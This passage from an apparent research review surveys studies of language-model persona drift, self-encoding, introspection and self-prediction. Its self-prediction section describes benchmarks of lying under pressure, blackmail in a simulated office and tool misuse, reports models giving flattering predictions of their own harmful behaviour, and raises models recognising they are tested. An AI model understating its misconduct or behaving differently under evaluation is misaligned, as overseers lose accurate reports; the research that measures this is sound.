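where each $\bar J$ is an average score. In one case, a model asked about its favourite programming language replied after the filler that it had no preferences, which scored 3. After the real session it chose Python, which scored 0, so the gap for that question was 3.

Ding and colleagues first tested 23 models on one long session, using five questions about coding. The gap was at least 0.3 points for 17 of them. Even among one company's models, it ranged from about zero for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

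Across the full set of sessions, the change was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. Most checkpoints gave the model a fixed amount of text, which could hide a slow build-up, but complete histories produced the same pattern. Compaction, which summarises old messages, did not reliably reset the change. The average gap changed by only −0.03 across 169 compactions.

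Real sessions from unrelated projects and shuffled sessions had similar effects, so the change seems to come from working material in general rather than from anything specific that happened between the user and the model.

The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on the judge. The main judge found an average gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5 across all sessions, but five judges disagreed even about whether the gap was positive. They agreed more about which models changed most. In a later round of tests, Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

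Models also answered direct questions about identity in nearly the same way after real sessions as after filler. A model that had started to express a love of Python would still call itself an AI. The score measures only how far an answer departs from the assistant's trained manner, so "I prefer Python" may be at least as accurate a self-description as "I have no preferences".

A short reminder brought nearly all the models back to that manner. But it included a statement that they had no aesthetic preferences, and some of the test questions were about preferences, so it partly supplied the answers. Ding and colleagues describe its effect as a general reset rather than a specific cure for drift.

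Three models also chose more accurate details for their next tool call after reading the original session than after reading an unrelated one. This gain almost disappeared when the next step belonged to a different task, so the change in persona did not cause it. Ding and colleagues attribute it to the file paths, error messages and code still in the model's context. When they counted missing or unreadable tool calls as failures, the gain was statistically clear for only one of the three models.

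### When the persona's instructions disappear

Many companies give an assistant a different name and character through the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The character can fade even while the instructions remain. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns.

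Repeating the full description of the character reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a brief reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Instructions that a model wrote to correct specific behaviours reduced it by 87%. However, that model had received ratings on the same 18 symptoms that Leins and colleagues used to measure drift, so it could tailor the instructions to the test.

A more abrupt change affected "Paul", a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord. When the user sent a greeting after a series of automatic checks, known as heartbeats, the model referred to Paul as somebody else and denied having access to Discord. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced the failure to Paul's coding harness, which included Paul's description in the system prompt at the start of a session but left it out whenever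 the session resumed. The earlier conversation and the harness's general instructions were still in the context.

Fraile Navarro recreated the problem with the same model. When the harness left out Paul's description after the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as a third person or replying only with the code for a completed check. When the harness included the description on every turn, none of the 20 sessions failed. The number of heartbeats made little difference, since all ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed.

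The missing description did not always have an immediate effect. After a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul, the model did not treat him as somebody else in any of 20 sessions. The conversation differed from a heartbeat in both form and content, so it is unclear which of the two maintained the character. Restoring the description at the next message also prevented the failure in all ten sessions tested.

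The change could also go unnoticed in a normal conversation. In sessions where the agent had apparently recovered after the user corrected it, Fraile Navarro asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 agents answered as Paul, whereas all 17 agents whose description had remained in place did so. The rest of the 18 typically answered as Claude, sometimes describing Paul as the bot's name.

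The categories behind this comparison changed after the coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names. The original categories gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The study covers one model and one harness, but it shows that a model can have a character's whole history in its context without speaking as that character. The system had lost the instruction to speak as Paul, and its answer "I'm Claude" was true of the underlying model.

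### Whether a network encodes itself differently from other people

A special internal place for facts about itself might help a model keep its self-description steady. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found no sign of such a place for descriptions given in the context. They first studied how Qwen3-32B keeps track of several characters. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits, such as being calm or athletic, and they used probes to try to decode the traits from the network's activity.

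When the model has read about Alice and is now reading about Bob, its activity encodes both characters' traits, but in different directions. Bogdan and Lindsey call these patterns slots, one for the current character and one for the previous one.

They then tested conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. In one version, the assistant described itself, so that "They wake at dawn" became "I wake at dawn". The probes decoded the assistant's traits from the same slots as other characters' traits, with about the same accuracy. They also found no special treatment of the assistant's traits in Llama-3.3-70B and a larger Qwen model.

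The self-descriptions were invented, though, and the experimenters wrote them into the assistant's turn. A model could encode the traits it acquires in training in a different way, so the result applies only to how a model handles a new claim about itself.

Models often keep track of which messages are their own. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in assistant, user and system messages, then compared the network's activity. In 13 of 25 open models, the assistant version produced activity distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also recognise their own messages when asked who wrote them, and none of the models without this difference could.

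Qwen3.8-27B attributed an assistant message to itself with a probability of 0.77. When Li and colleagues gave such messages the mark of a user message, this model and the five others they edited almost never attributed them to themselves. Giving user messages the mark of an assistant message made the models more likely to attribute them to themselves, although the size of the effect varied greatly.

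The two findings are compatible, because tracking who wrote a sentence is different from storing what it describes. A network can label "I wake at dawn" as its own message while encoding the early riser as it would any other character. The label also depends on context, since texts in Li and colleagues' test only had to appear in the assistant's place to receive it, even if the model had not written them.

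### A robot that has to work out what it is

In these experiments, the context told the model who it was supposed to be. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots*, instead gave a model sensor readings and asked it to infer what kind of thing it was. They connected Gemini 2.0 Flash to a wheeled robot about 58 centimetres wide. Separate navigation software drove the robot around while the model received:

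- camera images
- position, direction and speed from the wheels
- acceleration
- the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions
- a summary of its own earlier guesses

The instructions avoided technical names for the sensors. At each step, the model described what it was, its size, how it moved and its surroundings. A language model then scored each part of the answer from 0 to 5.

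The model's first answer, "static sensing unit", scored 0 for self-identification. Later answers described a mobile indoor robot, and the average score was 3.27. A score of 5 required naming the exact model of robot, which could hardly be inferred from the sensor data.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then removed one source of information at a time. Without the camera, the self-identification score fell to 1.66, and the model often described itself as an inspection drone holding a fixed position. It still received motion readings but could not see the floor. Without its earlier guesses, the model gave inconsistent answers, and its scores jumped between 0 and 5.

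Removing the wheel, acceleration or distance readings had only a small effect because these sources overlap. For example, a change in position also reveals speed. The experiment removed only one source at a time, so the readings may still be important. Removing all the motion readings together might have done much more damage.

The scoring is a serious weakness. The judge was also Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it may have shared the first model's biases about what a plausible answer looks like. The scores for size were also generous, averaging 3.14 even though the model underestimated the robot's length by 56% and overestimated its height by 51%. The judge rated whether the dimensions were plausible for a mobile robot, not how accurate they were.

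The prompt may also have revealed part of the answer. The model had to state what type of individual it was, and the answer format included the examples "a robot, a car or a human being". Even without this list, a stream of coordinates, speeds and obstacle distances suggests a machine. These clues did not fully determine the answer, though, because in the camera experiment the model could still mistake a wheeled robot for a drone.

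A simpler interpretation than self-recognition is that the model may have worked out what sort of device would produce these readings, as an engineer could from a recording, and then described that device as itself. One control would be to give the model the same recording and ask about "the device" instead. Another would be to supply readings from a drone, or from sensors carried by a person, without changing the instructions. If the model still called itself a wheeled robot, its answer would depend largely on the prompt or its own expectations. The published experiment used only one robot, so it cannot show how much the model's answer would change with a different body.

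## How well a model's account of itself matches its behaviour and abilities

A model's claim such as "I would not give in to pressure" is harder to check than a description of a robot's appearance, because it covers many possible situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) treated such claims as forecasts and scored them against the models' measured behaviour.

### Asking models to predict what they will do

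The nine tests include ones for demographic bias, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer, and blackmail in a simulated office. Each test measures a rate for the model under several conditions. The sycophancy test, for example, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one, and its conditions are subjects such as law or physics.

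The twelve entries were six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which measures whether a model can predict where it is more likely to misbehave. Suppose a model gives in on 10% of biology questions, 20% of law questions and 30% of physics questions. If it predicts 40%, 50% and 60%, its correlation is 1, even though every prediction is 30 percentage points too high. If it predicts 0% for every subject, as Llama-3.3 did, it scores 0. A separate score measures whether the predictions are too high or too low.

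| Who predicts, and about whom | Information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The model's rates in other conditions | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
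| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

The models may have reached 0.24 by using general knowledge of how AI assistants behave rather than knowledge of themselves. They did about as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

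The 0.35 overstates how well other models do, because averaging many forecasts cancels out some of their errors. A fairer comparison takes the models one at a time. Each model's predictions about itself had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to each model:

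$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{others}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{others}}$ is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that random noise in the measurements would allow. If $r_{\text{others}}$ is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 56%. The share was about 4% for the knowledge test, because the models mostly did worse on the same subjects, but it reached about 97% for tests of whether models follow company policy.

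The averages also hide large differences between tests. In the two airline tests, predictions were better when the question was about the model itself than when it was general (correlations of 0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). However, each correlation rests on only seven conditions, and other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did, or better. In a test of misusing tools under pressure, the general question gave much better predictions (0.43 against 0.06), because models asked about themselves mostly denied they would do it.

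Models may still have a little self-knowledge. When a model had the exact questions, its answers about itself still correlated with its behaviour at 0.12 after removing what other models' behaviour could predict. But this remaining correlation could also come from a better reading of the questions.

### Flattering predictions

On the six tests that measure something harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 15 percentage points when they were given only a description of the situation and 9 points when they were given the exact questions. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves, so the bias is not just a tendency to predict low numbers.

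Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the parts they had planned. But they had predicted in advance that models would underestimate their harmful behaviour, and they did.

The bias partly explains the score of 0.04, because a model that always answers "0%" can't show that it knows where it is more likely to misbehave. When models had to choose which of two situations was more likely to lead to the behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.22. Direct questions therefore miss some information that models can use, although much of it seems to be about AI assistants in general.

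Larger models' self-reports did not match their behaviour detectably better than smaller models' did. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, the correlation for direct self-reports was 0.02 higher for the leading models than for the smaller ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a small improvement is still possible. Some leading models also never misbehaved in certain tests, which left no differences in behaviour to predict. These models may be safer, or they may have recognised that they were being tested.

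### Training a model on its own record

A developer could measure a model's behaviour and train the model to report it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, using each model's tendency to answer "yes". In each training example, the model was given some questions and had to say how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate.

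All four models became better at predicting this tendency for new kinds of question. Llama-3.3's correlation, for example, rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the same weights produce both the prediction and the behaviour, so training one can change the other. A model that says yes 83% of the time might learn to report "83" but say yes only 70% of the time after training, so its report would be out of date.

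Llama's behaviour changed most, while Gemma's barely changed. After training, Qwen2.5's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85), as one would expect if it had learned to describe how it behaved before training. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, but in their published figures its predictions correlate more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74).

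Repeating the measurement and training might make the model's report match its behaviour, but each round would require new measurements. The gains also did not extend consistently to the other behavioural tests or to predictions made with the exact questions.

### Evidence for some self-access

Other experiments have found that models can report some things about themselves. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own next answer, such as its second word. The models did this better than other models trained on records of the same behaviour, which suggests that they used information about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn from those records.

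Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training with 30,000 examples. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of behaviour rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, compared with 43.2% for always giving the most common answer. Its predictions about broader tendencies hardly improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. These results confirm that models can learn to predict single answers, but not that they do so better than an outsider, because the figures only compare each model's performance before and after training.

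Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained into a habit, such as making risky choices, could describe it without having trained on any descriptions. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a related ability with preferences that a model could not guess from common sense. They trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with five randomly generated preferences. The training data contained only choices. The score of an option is

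$$U(x) = p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 + \dots + p_5x_5$$

where each *x* is a feature of the option, scaled from 0 to 1, and each *p* is the character's weight for that feature. Suppose Gregor Samsa is choosing a washing machine and cares only about noise (−3) and price (−1). A quiet, expensive machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.9 scores −1.5, while a loud, cheap one with 0.8 and 0.3 scores −2.7, so he chooses the quiet one.

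In a separate conversation, the model had to state the character's weights as numbers. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later in training, the first correlation rose to 0.92 and the second to 0.83. The model therefore began to report its weights accurately long after it began to choose accurately, and smaller models trained in the same way never reported theirs accurately.

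Where a network encodes its preferences seems to affect how well it can report them. A 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences much better when only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers were trained than when all 40 were. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if an early enough layer encodes it.

The researchers also measured how much each part of the trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. Measuring this similarity could be a way to check a self-report without knowing the right answer. But all the accurate models started from one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones from another, so the difference in similarity may partly reflect the checkpoints.

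### Detecting an inserted concept

A model can describe itself correctly because it has read or guessed the description, so researchers have also changed models' internal states and checked whether their reports change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told models that someone might insert a "thought" into their activity. He then added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, on some trials and nothing on the others.

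Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected an inserted concept about 20% of the time and gave almost no false alarms, according to the summary in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The models sometimes reported the insertion before they had written anything about the concept, so in those cases they couldn't have inferred it from their own text. Lindsey warns that the rest of what they say about the experience may be invented.

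Follow-up experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the models can detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) presents evidence that models detect something unusual but don't identify what it is. Inserting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it, so the model can name the concept correctly without any self-knowledge. The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the inserted concept, and the most common was "apple".

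*Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs that Qwen-32B and other open models can detect inserted concepts, and measured up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been inserted. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give 3.17 bits. The tendency to talk about an inserted concept might account for part of the measured information. The paper also cites evidence that models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activity from a matching change to their input, so they may be detecting any kind of anomaly.

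Training can make models much more reliable at detecting inserted concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5% of insertions, named the concept in 71.2% of cases and gave no false alarms. The concepts tested were all new to the models.

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report internal facts that, unlike inserted concepts, occur in normal use. One example is which "expert" processed the word "cat". Some networks divide a layer into many small parts called experts and send each token to only a few of them. One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess is almost always wrong. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities. He also recommends computing each correct answer from the model's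 current weights, so that it isn't taught about an earlier version of itself.

### One answer or many situations

Blandfort and Pawar suggest how these results could fit together, though they describe their explanation as an interpretation, not a finding. When a model reads a question, its activity already contains information about the answer it will give, and training can teach it to report that information. But the network may not encode how often the model gives in across hundreds of physics questions. That rate results from what the weights do in each case, much as a person may have no idea how often they say "actually" in a week.

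The results from single-answer training and from Geiping fit the explanation. The fictional characters are harder to fit, because a preference for quiet washing machines affects many choices, and the large model learned to report it from choices alone. The network may use the same encoding of "dislikes noise" every time it chooses for that character. The preference would then be present in each pass, even though it affects many situations. If so, a model could report a tendency when the network encodes it in one accessible place, however many answers it affects.

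Blandfort and Pawar propose some direct tests. One compares asking a model for its overall rate with asking about each question separately and averaging the answers. If the problem is combining information, averaging the separate answers should work better. Another test fits a linear probe to the model's activity while it answers questions. If the probe could decode the overall rate, the information would be present but the model would be failing to report it.

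### Knowing when to use a tool

If this explanation is right, a model should know reasonably well whether it needs a calculator for a particular sum, because that concerns a single question. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen and Llama models with three to eight billion weights. Each model attempted every question ten times without tools, and was counted as needing a tool for any question it failed at least once.

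They then gave the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. On arithmetic, between 26.5% and 54.0% of decisions were wrong by this standard, depending on the model. On the factual questions, the range was 30.8% to 41.8%. The mistakes were of different kinds:

| Model | Needed the calculator but didn't use it | Used the calculator without needing it |
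|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% |

The standard is strict, since a model that gets a question right 95% of the time still has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. Using a calculator for such a question is sensible. An unnecessary calculation usually takes little time, while skipping a necessary one can lead to a wrong answer. The overall error rate of 41.7% therefore makes Qwen3-8B's record look worse than it is. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the tool would have helped.

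Cheng, Fan and colleagues fitted one linear probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would use one. Both were often accurate, especially for arithmetic. But at the point where the model begins its answer, the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in its activity. In most cases where a model made the wrong decision, the first probe had correctly predicted whether it needed a tool. The researchers conclude that models make these mistakes mainly because they fail to act on what they know, which they call a knowing-doing gap.

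The first probe is weak evidence that the model recognises its need, because the probe could succeed by detecting only how long or complicated a sum is. If a probe were perfect, every wrong decision would look like a failure to act. When the models had to say directly whether they needed a tool, their answers on arithmetic correlated only weakly with their actual need (0.07 to 0.23), and they usually acted as they had said they would. By that measure, most of their failures came from misjudging whether they needed a tool.

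Cheng, Fan and colleagues used the first probe to force or block tool calls, which cut Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%. So a model's activity can contain useful information about a single question that the model neither reports accurately nor acts on.

### Recognising a need and acting on it

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks that required tools for all, some or none of their steps. They applied the same standard to every model, counting a tool as necessary if it did something that language models in general can't do alone, such as reading private data or getting today's weather.

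In one test, the models listed the tools they would need without using any. In the other, they did the task. The score for each is the overlap between the model's tools and the correct ones:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of tools in both sets}}{\text{number of tools in either set}}$$

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and today's weather there. The model needs only a weather service, so if it also looks up the capital in an encyclopedia, it scores 1/2. If a task needs no tools and the model uses none, it scores 1.

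The table gives average scores in per cent for three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode on:

| Task | GPT-5, listing | GPT-5, using | Claude, listing | Claude, using | Qwen3-Max, listing | Qwen3-Max, using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps need tools | 96.6 | 81.5 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 98.8 | 95.9 |
| Some steps need tools | 86.0 | 36.6 | 61.8 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 55.4 |
| No steps need tools | 94.2 | 58.5 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 18.6 |

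GPT-5 was much better at listing the right tools than at using them. When a task required no tools, Qwen3-Max often failed at both, while Claude correctly listed no tools but used some anyway 42% of the time.

Scoring tool use against a fixed standard can count a good decision as poor self-knowledge, because a tool that a model doesn't strictly need may still improve its answer. Qwen3-Max succeeded on 96.0% of tasks that required no tools, and GPT-5 on 60.8%. Across all 18 models, success on these tasks had a correlation of about −0.67 with the combined score for listing and using the right tools, based on the published figures. Some of the "unnecessary" tool calls may therefore have helped. Running the same tasks without tools, as Cheng, Fan and colleagues did for each question, would show how much they helped.
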